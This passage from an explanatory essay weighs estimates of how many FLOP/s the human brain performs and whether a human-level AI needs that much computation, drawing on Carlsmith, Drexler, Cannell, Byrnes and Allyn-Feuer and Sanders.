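The second neuron can do more interesting things with only 11% more computation. Branches of a tree merge as they approach the cell body, so a tree cannot have more merge points than inputs. Carlsmith calculates that even one subunit per input would increase the computation only about elevenfold. In the seven-layer network, by contrast, every unit can take input from every unit in the layer before it, which a tree doesn't allow.

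The example may understate the proportional increase from dendrites, because it counts every input at every step, while Carlsmith's main estimate counts an input only when a spike arrives. With 1,000 inputs at one spike per second each, that is one addition per millisecond, and the neuron without dendrites takes 11 FLOP per millisecond. If the ten subunits have to apply their non-linearities every millisecond, the neuron with dendrites takes 121, an elevenfold increase instead of 11%.

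Even so, the totals stay well below 10^21. At 121 FLOP per millisecond each, 10^11 neurons take about 10^16 FLOP/s, within the mechanistic range. With a subunit for each of the 1,000 inputs, they take about 10^18 FLOP/s. Real cells probably have far fewer subunits than inputs. *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* proposes counting the NMDA spikes a cell can produce at the same time without interference between them. If the spikes didn't have to be simultaneous, the count would approach the number of branches.

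This argument assumes that each non-linearity is simple and that signals flow only towards the cell body. But spikes can also travel back up the dendrites, although the dendritic tree still limits how far branches can influence each other. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted found the argument persuasive, but the neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann did not.

### Predicting a neuron and doing its job

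A neuron may do less useful computation than the network needed to predict it, even if no network with fewer than seven layers could make the prediction. Carlsmith points out that it may take a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but that doesn't mean the hurricane can do what the supercomputer does. One locust neuron helps the insect avoid collisions by responding to objects that grow larger in its view. Researchers think the complicated electrical behaviour of its dendrites and cell body amounts to taking logarithms, adding and multiplying. A program could do that calculation directly in a few operations, while a model of the cell would need many more.

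Beniaguev and colleagues suggested trying to teach a single pyramidal neuron to recognise handwritten digits, which should be possible if the neuron really has the abilities of a deep network. Success would be strong evidence for the high estimates. Paul Christiano, who advised on Carlsmith's report, was very skeptical that the neuron could learn this.

Several experts also thought that a neuron handles too little information to need much computation. If it has 1,000 to 10,000 inputs, each carrying one spike per second timed to the millisecond, it receives roughly 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second and sends out perhaps 10 bits per second. But a small input can require a lot of computation. Factoring RSA-240, a number about 800 bits long, took around 900 years of processor time. Neurons don't appear to be solving problems of that sort, so the argument is some evidence that they need little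 computation, but nobody has used it to estimate a number of FLOP/s.

Evolution is another reason to think neurons are simple, since human neurons look much like those of simple animals, which presumably did simple things. Erik De Schutter drew nearly the opposite lesson, that evolution works by adding complexity.

### Counting groups instead of cells

The mechanistic method's estimate may also be too high because the method models every neuron separately, while a group of neurons may encode only a few variables. Individual neurons are noisy, so a brain might use hundreds of them to represent something like the angle of an elbow, which a computer can store as one reliable number.

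Simulating the variables that groups of neurons represent, instead of each neuron, could take far less computation. Suppose 1,000 neurons each fire once per second and send signals to 1,000 neurons in another group. At one FLOP per spike through a synapse, that takes a million FLOP/s. If each group represents only ten variables, and each new variable is a weighted sum of the old ones, a program needs 100 weights. With one multiplication and one addition per weight, updating the sums 100 times a second takes 20,000 FLOP/s, a fiftieth as much. Nobody knows how much of the brain could be summarised like this.

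The V100 chip shows how much the choice of unit can matter. Counting its transistors gave a figure about 200,000 times too high, because each FLOP takes a great many of them working together. Someone who knew only about the transistors couldn't tell how many to count as one unit.

Summaries can leave out something important, though. About 30 neurons in a crab's stomach produce the rhythms that move the stomach's muscles, and a simple program could probably generate such rhythms without modelling neurons. But Eve Marder, who studies this circuit, told Carlsmith that its biological details also help it move smoothly from one rhythm to another, which most models fail to reproduce. Overall, Carlsmith finds the case for a figure below his range stronger than the case for one above it.

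### A ceiling from energy

Physics sets a limit that we can calculate without knowing which details of a neuron matter. A device that erases a bit may start in either of two states but always ends in the same one. Its entropy, which measures how many states it could be in, therefore falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. Total entropy can't fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. At temperature T, the device must therefore release at least kT ln 2 of heat. This is Landauer's principle, which Rolf Landauer published in 1961.

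Erasing a bit at body temperature (about 310 kelvin) releases at least 1.38 × 10^−23 × 310 × ln 2 joules of heat, or about 3 × 10^−21 joules. The brain's 20 watts therefore allow at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. Sandberg's *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (2016) gives 1.6 × 10^22, but it uses 1.3 × 10^−21 joules per bit, less than half the correct value at body temperature.

Carlsmith calls this approach the limit method. Turning the result into a ceiling on FLOP/s requires assuming that the brain erases at least one bit for every FLOP a computer would need for the same work. That is plausible but not guaranteed. Landauer's principle applies to erasing information, and a reversible computation, one that keeps enough information to work backwards from its result to its inputs, need not erase any. A physical process can also be hard to simulate even if it erases very little. Current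 spreading through a dendrite, for example, follows equations that a computer may have to solve in many small steps. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that the brain's tasks require more FLOP/s than this limit, and some of the experts he consulted were quite confident of it, but he doesn't consider the method conclusive.

The real figure is probably far lower, because synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times as much energy as they theoretically need to handle their information, according to an estimate Carlsmith cites. Dividing the ceiling by those factors gives roughly 10^14 to 10^17 bits per second. Sandberg gets a much lower number from a study of simple model neurons, in which a network lost about one bit per neuron per spike. If each neuron spiked once per second, the whole brain would lose 10^11 bits per second, which would require less than a billionth of a watt. He calls this a very weak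 bound because it covers only the information lost when very simple neurons fire.

If neurons themselves performed the seven-layer network's 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s and erased only four bits per operation, they would exceed this ceiling, needing more power than the whole brain uses. Unless neurons compute almost reversibly, the network imitating them must do far more arithmetic than they could.

### A check from signal traffic

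Another way to compare brains with computers is to measure how fast they move information, which Carlsmith calls the communication method. AI Impacts uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how quickly a computer can follow links through a large network. In a brain, each synapse is a link and each spike that crosses it is one traversal. AI Impacts estimates that the brain makes 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 traversals per second.

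It then looked at eight supercomputers for which both measures were available. The median machine performed 1.9 billion traversals per second for every trillion FLOP/s. If brains had the same ratio, the brain's traffic would correspond to between 0.9 × 10^16 and 33.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which overlaps the upper part of the mechanistic range and extends slightly above it.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both methods start from the same quantities. AI Impacts got its range for traversals by multiplying its estimates of the number of synapses in the brain (1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14) and the average firing rate of neurons (0.1 to 2 times per second). The supercomputer ratio then implies about 530 FLOP for each spike through a synapse, whereas Carlsmith allows 1 to 100. That ratio depends on how engineers divided supercomputers' resources between arithmetic and communication, and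 AI Impacts has not investigated whether brains have a similar balance. If a brain devotes a larger share of its resources to carrying signals than a supercomputer does, it does less arithmetic per signal and the estimate is too high.

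## What follows when a small network matches one function of the brain?

What Carlsmith calls the functional method estimates the brain's computation from a machine that already does one of the brain's jobs, such as recognising objects. It divides the machine's computation by the fraction of the brain that does that job. If the machine needs 10^10 FLOP/s and the job takes up a thousandth of the brain, the estimate for the whole brain is 10^13 FLOP/s. Unlike counting the brain's parts, this method doesn't require deciding which details of a neuron matter.

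The machine may not do the job quite as well as a person, so the calculation needs a third number:

whole brain = machine's FLOP/s × extra cost of full human performance ÷ share of the brain

The machine's FLOP/s is easy to measure. The multiplier for extra computation is 1 if the machine matches people, and higher if closing a remaining gap would take more computation. Nobody has a good way to measure either this multiplier or the share.

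### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec applied this method to the retina, whose job is unusually clear and resembles what robot vision programs were already doing. He sets out the calculation in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998). The optic nerve, which carries the retina's output to the brain, has about a million fibres. Each fibre carries signals about one small patch of the image, indicating how brightness differs from place to place or from moment to moment. Moravec counted each signal as the detection of an edge or a movement. Robot vision programs took about 100 computer instructions to make one such detection, and the retina seems to process about ten images per second:

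10^6 fibres × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gives an estimate of 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. That is only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, probably too few to simulate one, as Moravec acknowledged. He was estimating for efficient programs that reproduce the combined work of about a thousand neurons without simulating each one.

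An estimate for the retina can also be scaled to the whole brain by weight, neurons or synapses, and even the volume ratio is uncertain. Carlsmith gives factors of 4,000 to 100,000 for volume or weight, partly because one source puts the retina's weight at 0.02 grams and another at 0.4. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Depending on which factor is used, an estimate of 10^9 for the retina becomes anything from 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain. Sandberg preferred to scale by neurons because the two tissues differ in structure. Moravec argued that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, in which case counting neurons overstates the retina's size relative to the brain.

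The starting figure is also incomplete, because the retina does more than detect edges and movement. It also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash does not appear, and adjusts to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day.

### Networks that predict the retina's signals

Neuroscientists have since trained artificial networks to predict the spikes that the retina sends down the optic nerve. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer network on the responses of salamander cells to natural scenes. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the real responses, against a ceiling of about 0.8 set by the cells' own reliability. Batty and colleagues (2017) used a network that feeds its earlier state back into each new step. It captured about 80% of the explainable variation in the responses of primate cells. Carlsmith estimated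 what each network would imply for a whole retina and a whole brain:

| Basis of the estimate | Operations per second for each optic nerve fibre | For the retina | For the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's edge and motion detection | 1,000 | 10^9 | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Maheswaranathan and colleagues' network | 10^7 | 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^19 |
| Batty and colleagues' network | 10^8 | 10^14 | 10^17 to 10^20 |

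The networks raise the estimate for the retina by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. The increase depends partly on how many cells can share one network. The salamander network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict one cell but hardly more to predict many, because most of the computation is in the first layer. If the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment share the network, it takes about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell. Carlsmith assumed that 2,500 cells share it, which lowers the figure to 10^7, but he had no firm basis for assuming that many cells.

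The tasks also differ, because Moravec asked how much computation it takes to find edges and movement, while these networks predict individual cells' spikes. Like the network that imitated the pyramidal cell, they may do far more arithmetic than the job requires. The salamander network uses 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s on a black-and-white image of 50 by 50 pixels. With half as many FLOP/s, an image classifier can name the main object in each of ten colour images per second, each 224 by 224 pixels.

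However, neither network does everything a retina does. Both were trained on a narrow range of scenes, and neither adapts to changing light. Even a perfect estimate of the retina's computation might not apply to the cortex, which has denser connections, more feedback and probably more capacity to learn. Carlsmith takes the two networks as weak evidence that the brain needs more than his mechanistic range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

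### From image classification to the whole brain

The image classifier in that comparison is EfficientNet-B2, a network designed to use little computation. On ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, the network's five guesses for each photograph include the correct category about 95% of the time. At least one person who took this test scored 94.9%. Classifying one image takes 10^9 FLOP. People can recognise about ten images per second, so matching their speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s.

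Some evidence supports comparing such a network with the visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that processes what the eyes see. Units in the early layers of image classifiers respond to lines and edges, as do neurons in V1, the first area of the visual cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Carlsmith cites a study of monkeys by Cadena and colleagues (2019), in which a model built on an image classifier explained 51.6% of the explainable variation in V1 neurons' firing. A network trained directly on the neurons' responses explained slightly less, 49.8%.

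To scale up, Carlsmith assumed that the visual cortex holds 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, and V1 alone 0.3 to 3%. He then made three guesses about how much of the visual cortex does the classifier's job and how much more computation full human performance would take:

| Estimate | Share of the visual cortex | Share of the whole brain | Extra cost of full human performance | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
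|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1 to 1% | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01 to 0.1% | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 0.3% (or 1% of V1) | 0.003 to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

In the middle row, for example, 10^10 FLOP/s times 100 is 10^12. Dividing by 0.1% gives 10^15, and dividing by 0.01% gives 10^16.

The answers span a factor of about 30,000, although all of them start from the same 10^10 FLOP/s. They differ by a factor of 10 in the number of neurons in the visual cortex, about 30 in the share of the cortex, and 100 in the multiplier for extra computation, which is 10, 100 or 1,000. The multiplier of 10 allows for finer images, since the classifier takes in about 150,000 numbers and the optic nerve has a million fibres. The 100 comes from a larger network, BiT-L, which copes better with unfamiliar photographs. Carlsmith reached 1,000 by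 adding another factor of 10 that he says he "pulled" out of "thin air", and he doesn't regard the result as an upper limit.

To get an estimate well above 10^17 FLOP/s from the table, one has to assume that EfficientNet-B2 uses a thousandth of the computation needed to do the work of 1% of V1. He finds this assumption extreme, so he takes it as a weak sign that his mechanistic range isn't far too low. But classifying whole images is one of the less computationally demanding tasks in machine vision. EfficientDet-D7, a network that finds and labels several objects in a picture, takes 3 × 10^11 FLOP per image, 300 times as much as EfficientNet-B2.

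### Speech and translation

Eric Drexler made similar comparisons in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, but reached lower figures. Besides image classification, he considered Baidu's Deep Speech 2, which transcribed spoken English and Mandarin about as accurately as people, and Google's translation system, which reportedly approached human quality. His assumptions imply the following:

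| Task at human speed | Machine's FLOP/s | Assumed share of the brain | Implied FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ten images per second | 10^10 | 0.1% | 10^13 |
| Transcribing speech as someone talks | 10^9 | 0.1% | 10^12 |
| Translating one sentence per second | 10^11 | 1% | 10^13 |

Drexler compared the brain with a machine that performed about 10^15 FLOP/s and cost $150,000 in 2017. He estimated that the machine had 100 to 1,000 times the brain's capacity on these three tasks, and about ten times on Moravec's retina calculation. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s probably equals or exceeds the brain's raw capacity. This is the estimate below 10^15 in AI Impacts' survey.

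The conclusion can hold even if the estimated share of the brain used for each task is far off. For the brain to need more than 10^15 FLOP/s, image classification would have to use less than a hundred-thousandth of the brain, speech transcription less than a millionth and translation less than a ten-thousandth. Drexler found it implausible that all these tasks need so little. The visual cortex alone occupies more than a tenth of the brain, and he thought the early, network-like stages of vision must take up at least a thousandth.

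Drexler's figure for images is far below Carlsmith's middle estimate mainly because Drexler doesn't multiply the machine's computation by an extra factor. Combining Carlsmith's factor of 100 with Drexler's share of 0.1% gives 10^15 instead of 10^13. Drexler left the factor out because his share covers only the part of the brain that would be needed to do what the machine does, not everything a person does when looking or listening. For translation, he counts vocabulary, grammar and idiom but not broader understanding. A machine with limited abilities therefore corresponds to a smaller share of the brain instead of needing a higher multiplier. Both methods require someone to judge how much of the human ability the machine has reproduced.

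### Does a brain region do one job?

Dividing a network's computation by the share of the brain that performs the same function makes sense only if a distinct part of the brain performs that function. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted considered it inaccurate to think that each region of the cortex does its own task, as many neuroscientists once did. In mice, the same V1 neurons represent both what the animal sees and how it is moving. Their response to an identical picture also changes with the mouse's estimate of where it is in a virtual maze.

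The monkey recordings suggest that image classifiers can predict about 7% of the variation in V1's firing. Cadena and colleagues recorded from 307 neurons. The picture accounted for more than 15% of the variation in only about half of them, and in that half the average was about 28%. Image classifiers can predict roughly half of the part that depends on the picture, and multiplying a half by 28% and by a half again gives 7%. The classifiers' share of V1's computation may be different, because activity they can't predict may still contribute to recognising objects.

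Some brain regions are more specialised. *The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition* (2023) describes neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a later stage of visual processing, that respond more to faces than to other objects. Researchers have found a causal link between these neurons and face perception. This makes it more reasonable to attribute a task to one part of the brain, though the same neurons may also have other functions.

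Carlsmith's main worry is that the share may have no correct value. He compares estimating it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. It would make little sense to answer that the fraction is hard to know but must be at least a millionth. If machine vision and the visual cortex differ that much, Drexler can't support his conclusion by choosing a very small share, because no share would be meaningful.

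Even a well-defined share would show only how much of the brain a task uses, not how much computation the task needs. A person multiplying two 32-bit numbers mentally uses a great many neurons, but a computer does it in one FLOP. Vision is a fairer test than mental arithmetic because evolution has had a long time to make brains good at spotting food and predators.

### What an equal test score leaves out

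EfficientNet-B2 matches a person's score on ImageNet using 10^10 FLOP/s. But the functional method needs the compute required to match a person's ability to recognise objects, including in odd positions and unfamiliar surroundings. *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, a forum post that scales up from the visual cortex in the same way, assumes that image recognition is "about equally good as human raters", and therefore treats a similar score as a similar ability.

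*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) tested that assumption. Objects in ordinary photographs tend to appear in typical places and positions, so a network can learn to recognise a frying pan partly from the cooker underneath it. The ObjectNet photographs remove such clues by showing objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Recognition models performed 40 to 45% worse on them than on other benchmarks.

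Only part of that drop shows a gap between machines and people. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (Borji, 2021) found that many ObjectNet images are hard for people too, and that people and models tend to struggle with the same ones. Borji also ran the models on the objects alone instead of the whole scene. This improved their performance by around 20 to 30%, but recovered only around 10 to 15% of the loss that Barbu and colleagues had reported. The background therefore caused some of the drop, but the models still did badly without it.

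Geirhos and colleagues (2018), whose experiment Carlsmith describes, compared networks with people more directly. They showed people pictures for 200 milliseconds and gave the same pictures to networks. On images like those in the networks' training, the networks were more than five percentage points more accurate than the people. When the experimenters altered the images, the people generally did better than the networks. Testing only the unaltered images would have suggested that the networks had already surpassed human vision.

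These failures don't show that the functional method's estimates are too low by any particular amount. Closing the gap might require a larger network, which would use more computation per image, or only different training, which need not. BiT-L reached 80% accuracy on ObjectNet when allowed five labels per image, a 25% improvement on the previous best, and it uses about 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2. But the two networks differed in training as well as size, so BiT-L's score alone can't show how much of the improvement came from the extra computation. Later experiments have examined the effect of size more closely, but when Drexler and Carlsmith made their estimates, no vision network generalised as well as people, so neither could measure how much computation full human performance would require.

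Whether 10^15 FLOP/s is enough depends on the missing number. Drexler's figure of 0.1% for image classification's share of the brain gives an estimate of 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain if better training alone can close the gap. If closing the gap takes a network that uses 1,000 times as much computation, the estimate is 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times the capacity of his machine.

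## Must a human-level AI compute as much as a brain?

Suppose 10^15 FLOP/s really is enough to do everything a human brain does. It is tempting to conclude that a machine with a hundredth of that speed can't match a person. With F standing for the estimate, the argument runs as follows:

1. The human brain performs certain tasks.
2. With the right software, a computer running at F FLOP/s could do whatever the brain does to perform them.
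3. Therefore F is enough for those tasks.
4. No other method of performing them takes much less computation.
5. Therefore a machine needs about F.

Counting synapses or scaling up from the retina gives evidence only for the second step. If that step holds, F is enough. Showing that F is required also takes evidence that the brain's method is close to the best possible, and neither way of estimating F provides it.

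Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge when you know of only one other bridge across the river. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough, but you don't know the minimum. If the old bridge is steel, you first have to work out how many bricks could replace the steel. The brain is more like the steel bridge, since it doesn't run on floating point operations.

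Paul Christiano suggested to Carlsmith that there may be an exception, because he expected that for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of the brain. If so, F would be close to a requirement for a machine that needs to do everything a person can do, though not for one that only needs to write software. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

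How much compute human-level AI needs can also depend on what people can build. A program that matches a person at 10^12 FLOP/s might exist in principle without anyone finding it. The first human-level systems could then need more than F, even if F is far above the theoretical minimum.

### Did evolution find a near-optimal design?

The best reason to think a human-level AI must compute as much as a brain is that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to make brains efficient. Brains use a lot of energy, and an ancestor who could think equally well with less would have needed less food. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, add that engineers still have trouble replicating evolved systems such as muscles and photosynthesis. They ask why the first human-level AI should be any more efficient than a mature, evolved brain.

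But selection favours saving energy, not necessarily saving arithmetic. A brain may do best with a huge number of slow, low-energy operations, while a chip does best with fewer fast ones. Selection also favoured only abilities that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Chess was not one of them, and Christiano remarked in 2018 that a program with a "brain" much smaller than an insect's can play it much better than people. Steven Byrnes checked this roughly in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), comparing fewer than 50 million parameters for a superhuman chess network with about a billion synapses for a honey bee. Christiano thought that science makes better use of human brains than chess does, but that it wasn't clear how much better.

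Evolution was also limited to slow, unreliable parts. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, and their signals travel at up to 100 metres per second. Both figures are roughly a million times lower than in a computer. Byrnes thinks the cerebellum, which holds most of the brain's neurons, is a workaround for slow signals. If he is right, a machine with fast signals could do without it. Neurons are also noisy and sometimes die, so a brain may need spare neurons that a computer could do without.

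The human genome holds about six billion bits, less than one for every 10,000 synapses, so it can't specify each connection. Evolution must have shaped mainly the rules by which a brain grows and learns. Byrnes thinks a small team of programmers could work out the important rules with some trial and error. But a short set of rules can still produce an efficient brain, so the small genome is better evidence that the brain's design is simple than that it is wasteful.

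A brain also has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, whereas a data centre can fill a building and draw megawatts. Engineers can therefore use some designs that these limits ruled out for brains, such as running the same parts faster on far more power.

Finally, evolution can't start from scratch. It modifies existing animals, and every intermediate form has to survive. In the human eye, for example, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a gap in them, which causes a blind spot, though this has little effect on people's vision. The octopus's eye has its fibres behind those cells and has no blind spot. The brain may contain similar accidents of history.

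All of this makes it doubtful that the brain uses the least possible computation, but it doesn't show how much less would be enough. Byrnes doesn't expect a cleverer design to save much. When people propose better ways to organise intelligence, he usually concludes that the brain already works that way or that its own way is better. He guesses that leaving out irrelevant functions such as smell would roughly halve the computation.

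### Is the brain close to physical limits?

Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* makes the most detailed case that the brain has little room for improvement. Cannell, who writes about AI and computer hardware, calculates the minimum energy a brain-sized computer would need for its two main operations, sending signals and combining them at synapses.

For signals, he assumes that moving one bit reliably along a nanometre of wire takes at least 10^−19 joules. His figures imply that the brain has about 10^18 nanometres (a million kilometres) of wiring, carrying an average of 10 bits per second. Multiplying the three numbers gives 1 watt.

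He assumes that the more precise synapses do the equivalent of multiplying 8-bit numbers. An analog device that does this needs about 100,000 charged particles to average out the noise. At the lowest useful voltage, that comes to another 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain. Since he puts the brain's actual power at 10 watts, he concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for a computer its size.

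A smaller brain would need less energy for its wiring but would be harder to cool. Cannell calculates that a brain with a tenth of the radius and the same power would reach about 1,180 kelvin without active cooling. He also argues that the brain's slowness is efficient, because power rises in proportion to speed. Running the same design a thousand times faster would take about 10 kilowatts.

This seems to contradict the estimate, cited by Carlsmith, that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the theoretical minimum energy. Much of the difference comes from how much energy use is treated as unavoidable. The estimate Carlsmith cites starts from roughly the minimum energy for handling a single bit, while Cannell's minimum includes 100,000 particles for every operation at a synapse. If most synapses could work with less precision, his minimum would be lower. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic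 Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, objects that this gives claims about what is practical to engineer the authority of the laws of thermodynamics, which people rightly treat as almost beyond dispute.

Cannell's physics concerns the energy used per operation, so even if it is right, it doesn't show that the brain needs so many operations. Cannell accepts that brains are probably inefficient at recent tasks such as multiplying large numbers, and he leaves out the efficiency of the methods people learn, such as those for discovering new physics.

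For older tasks, Cannell relies mainly on evidence from vision. People can recognise what they see in 100 milliseconds to a second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred steps at about 10 milliseconds each. Cannell takes this as a sign that the circuit is near-optimal. But millions of neurons may work in parallel at every step, so a method with few steps can still use a lot of computation. A faster machine could take more steps and skip work that turns out to be unnecessary. Cannell also notes that artificial networks trained on natural images learn features like those in the visual cortex. This suggests that brains and machines find similar solutions, but not that those solutions take the same amount of computation. He acknowledges that it is difficult to draw firm conclusions about how efficient brain circuits are.

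Even if the brain is efficient, matching its computation might not be hard. Cannell puts the brain at about 2 × 10^14 synapses, each active once every two seconds and performing one to ten operations each time, which gives only 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second. He therefore thinks a single graphics chip from 2021 can do arithmetic fast enough to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, though it has far too little memory.

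It might also be possible to learn with less computation than a brain uses. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that a lifetime of human learning takes 10^24 FLOP and argues that the physical limit is lower still. This estimate covers only training, however, and a system that needed less computation to learn would not necessarily need less to run.

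### Fewer connections, more knowledge

Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, said in a 2023 interview with MIT Technology Review that the brain has 100 trillion connections and large language models have half a trillion to a trillion at most. Yet he thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, contained hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person has. He suggested that artificial networks might have a better learning algorithm than the brain.

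The comparison is good evidence that a network doesn't need 10^14 connections to store a lot of knowledge. It is weaker evidence about how much compute a human-level AI needs to run, because recalling facts is only part of what people do, and because the number of connections doesn't determine how often a system uses them.

Language models have also read far more than any person. Cannell estimates that GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, trained on about 100 billion words, ten times as many as an older person has encountered in a lifetime. The brain's extra connections may help it learn from so little. Byrnes suggests, for example, that the brain might use most of its capacity to keep track of a vast number of unlikely hypotheses, in case the evidence for one of them builds up. A machine could discard nearly all of these once it had finished learning, but it might still need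 them if it had to keep learning at work, as people do.

Cannell reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Hinton's. He looked at how the GPT models improved with size and expected that a model would need slightly more than 10^14 parameters, about as many as the brain has synapses, to roughly match people. If systems with far fewer parameters now match people at demanding work, his forecast was too high.

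### Could one graphics card be enough?

In January 2023 Byrnes gave a 75% probability that a single gaming computer with an RTX 4090, then a top consumer graphics card, could run a human-level AI at human speed. By "human-level" he meant able to do innovative science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumed a mature design, three years after the method had become widely known. He gave an 85% probability that a gaming computer on sale in 2033 could run such an AI at no less than a fifth of human speed.

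He starts from Carlsmith's estimate of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second. He lowers the top of the range to 10^14, because he thinks 10^14 synapses and 0.1 spikes per second are better guesses than Carlsmith's upper figures. He counts one FLOP for each spike through a synapse, so the total is at most 10^14 FLOP/s. The card can do 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

Byrnes calls 10^14 a very conservative upper bound, because a program could use the brain's learning methods without simulating neurons. He guesses that this would reduce the computation by another factor of 100, but says he offers no justification for the number. In December 2025 he added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 video game console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to imitate it perfectly in real time on a 3-gigahertz computer, although less exact imitations had run well on 25-megahertz computers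 in the 1990s.

Giving up exactness therefore reduced the necessary clock speed by a factor of more than 100, but the less exact imitation still needed about eight times the console's own speed. Although clock speed is only a rough measure of computation, the example illustrates that moving a program to unsuitable hardware takes extra computation, even when the imitation doesn't have to copy every detail.

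The 10^14 bound is also less conservative than Byrnes suggests. It assumes one FLOP for each spike arriving at a synapse, which is the bottom of Carlsmith's range for synapses and leaves little for learning or for computing when each neuron fires. The top of Carlsmith's range, 10^17 FLOP/s, would require about 1,200 such cards.

Others doubt that the card could use its full speed. Graphics cards reach their rated speeds on dense grids of numbers, in which every entry takes part in the calculation. In the brain, each neuron connects to only a small fraction of the others, and few neurons fire at any moment. If a dense grid needs ten entries for every synapse, 10^14 synapses become 10^15 entries, most of them zero. Updating the grid 100 times a second would take 10^17 operations per second, a thousand times Byrnes's bound. Better software or different chips could avoid much of this waste, but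 his claim was about an existing card.

Memory is another obstacle. At one byte per synapse, 10^14 synapses would fill 100 terabytes, and an RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes. The card can also read only about 10^12 bytes per second from its memory. If every spike through a synapse required reading one byte, handling 10^14 of them per second would take about 100 cards. Cannell estimates that a brain-sized network needs about 1,000 graphics chips just to hold it, but that those chips could run about 1,000 copies at once, or one copy per chip.

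Byrnes replies that a machine has to store what a person knows, not a number for every synapse. He guesses that about a tenth of the cortex mainly stores the kind of information found in a language model, that GPT-3 would compress to 100 gigabytes, and that it holds about 100 times as much of this information as a person does. That works out to roughly one gigabyte for a tenth of the cortex and ten gigabytes for all of it. In June 2024 he raised his upper limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. This is more than the card can hold, but Byrnes kept his original probabilities. He argues that most memories are not in use at any given time, so the machine would rarely need to read all of them.

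Cannell objects that compressing the information would greatly increase the computation needed to use it. To test this, Byrnes compares GPT-3 with the language areas of the brain. If the cortex performs 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of it would use 3 × 10^12 FLOP in 0.3 seconds, his guess at the length of a thought. He puts a forward and backward pass through GPT-3 at 3 × 10^11 FLOP, a tenth as much. But a forward pass takes two FLOP per parameter and a backward pass takes twice that, so the total should be about 10^12 FLOP, which reduces GPT-3's advantage to a factor of three. The comparison also assumes that one pass through GPT-3 does as much useful thinking as 0.3 seconds of brain activity, which nobody has shown.

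Byrnes lowered his probabilities somewhat after hearing from Cannell. He worries most that researchers will miss some principle that saves the brain a great deal of computation, and will make up for it with larger machines. Most forecasters were less optimistic. When he wrote, the median forecast of 108 people on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for a human-level system five years after the first one. At the other extreme, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence could probably fit human-level intelligence onto a 286, a 1982 computer chip. Byrnes doubts this, partly because a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory.

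### The case for far more

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, at least a million times Byrnes's upper bound. Ari Allyn-Feuer works on AI for the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a physicist, was at OpenAI when they made the estimate. They start from about 10^15 FLOP/s and multiply it by roughly 1,000 because they think real neurons are that much more complex than artificial ones. They then multiply by 100 because a neuron that fires once a second could have fired about 100 times and must compute each time whether to fire.

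The factor of 1,000 comes from a network of about 1,000 units that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate a pyramidal cell. The network predicted the behavior of a computer model of a neuron, although Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe it as predicting laboratory data from a real one. The size of a network that predicts a cell also doesn't show how much computation the cell's function requires.

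Carlsmith's estimate does not need the factor-of-100 correction, because his separate budget for firing decisions already covers the time when a neuron stays silent.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also misreport Carlsmith's conclusions. They write that his four methods converge on a range of roughly 10^15 to 10^21 FLOP/s, which puts their own estimate near the top. His mechanistic range starts a hundred times lower, and the figures 10^15 and 10^21 come from his two statements of probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders present his central estimate, 10^15, as a minimum. They also treat his figures as a measure of what the brain itself computes, which he was not estimating.

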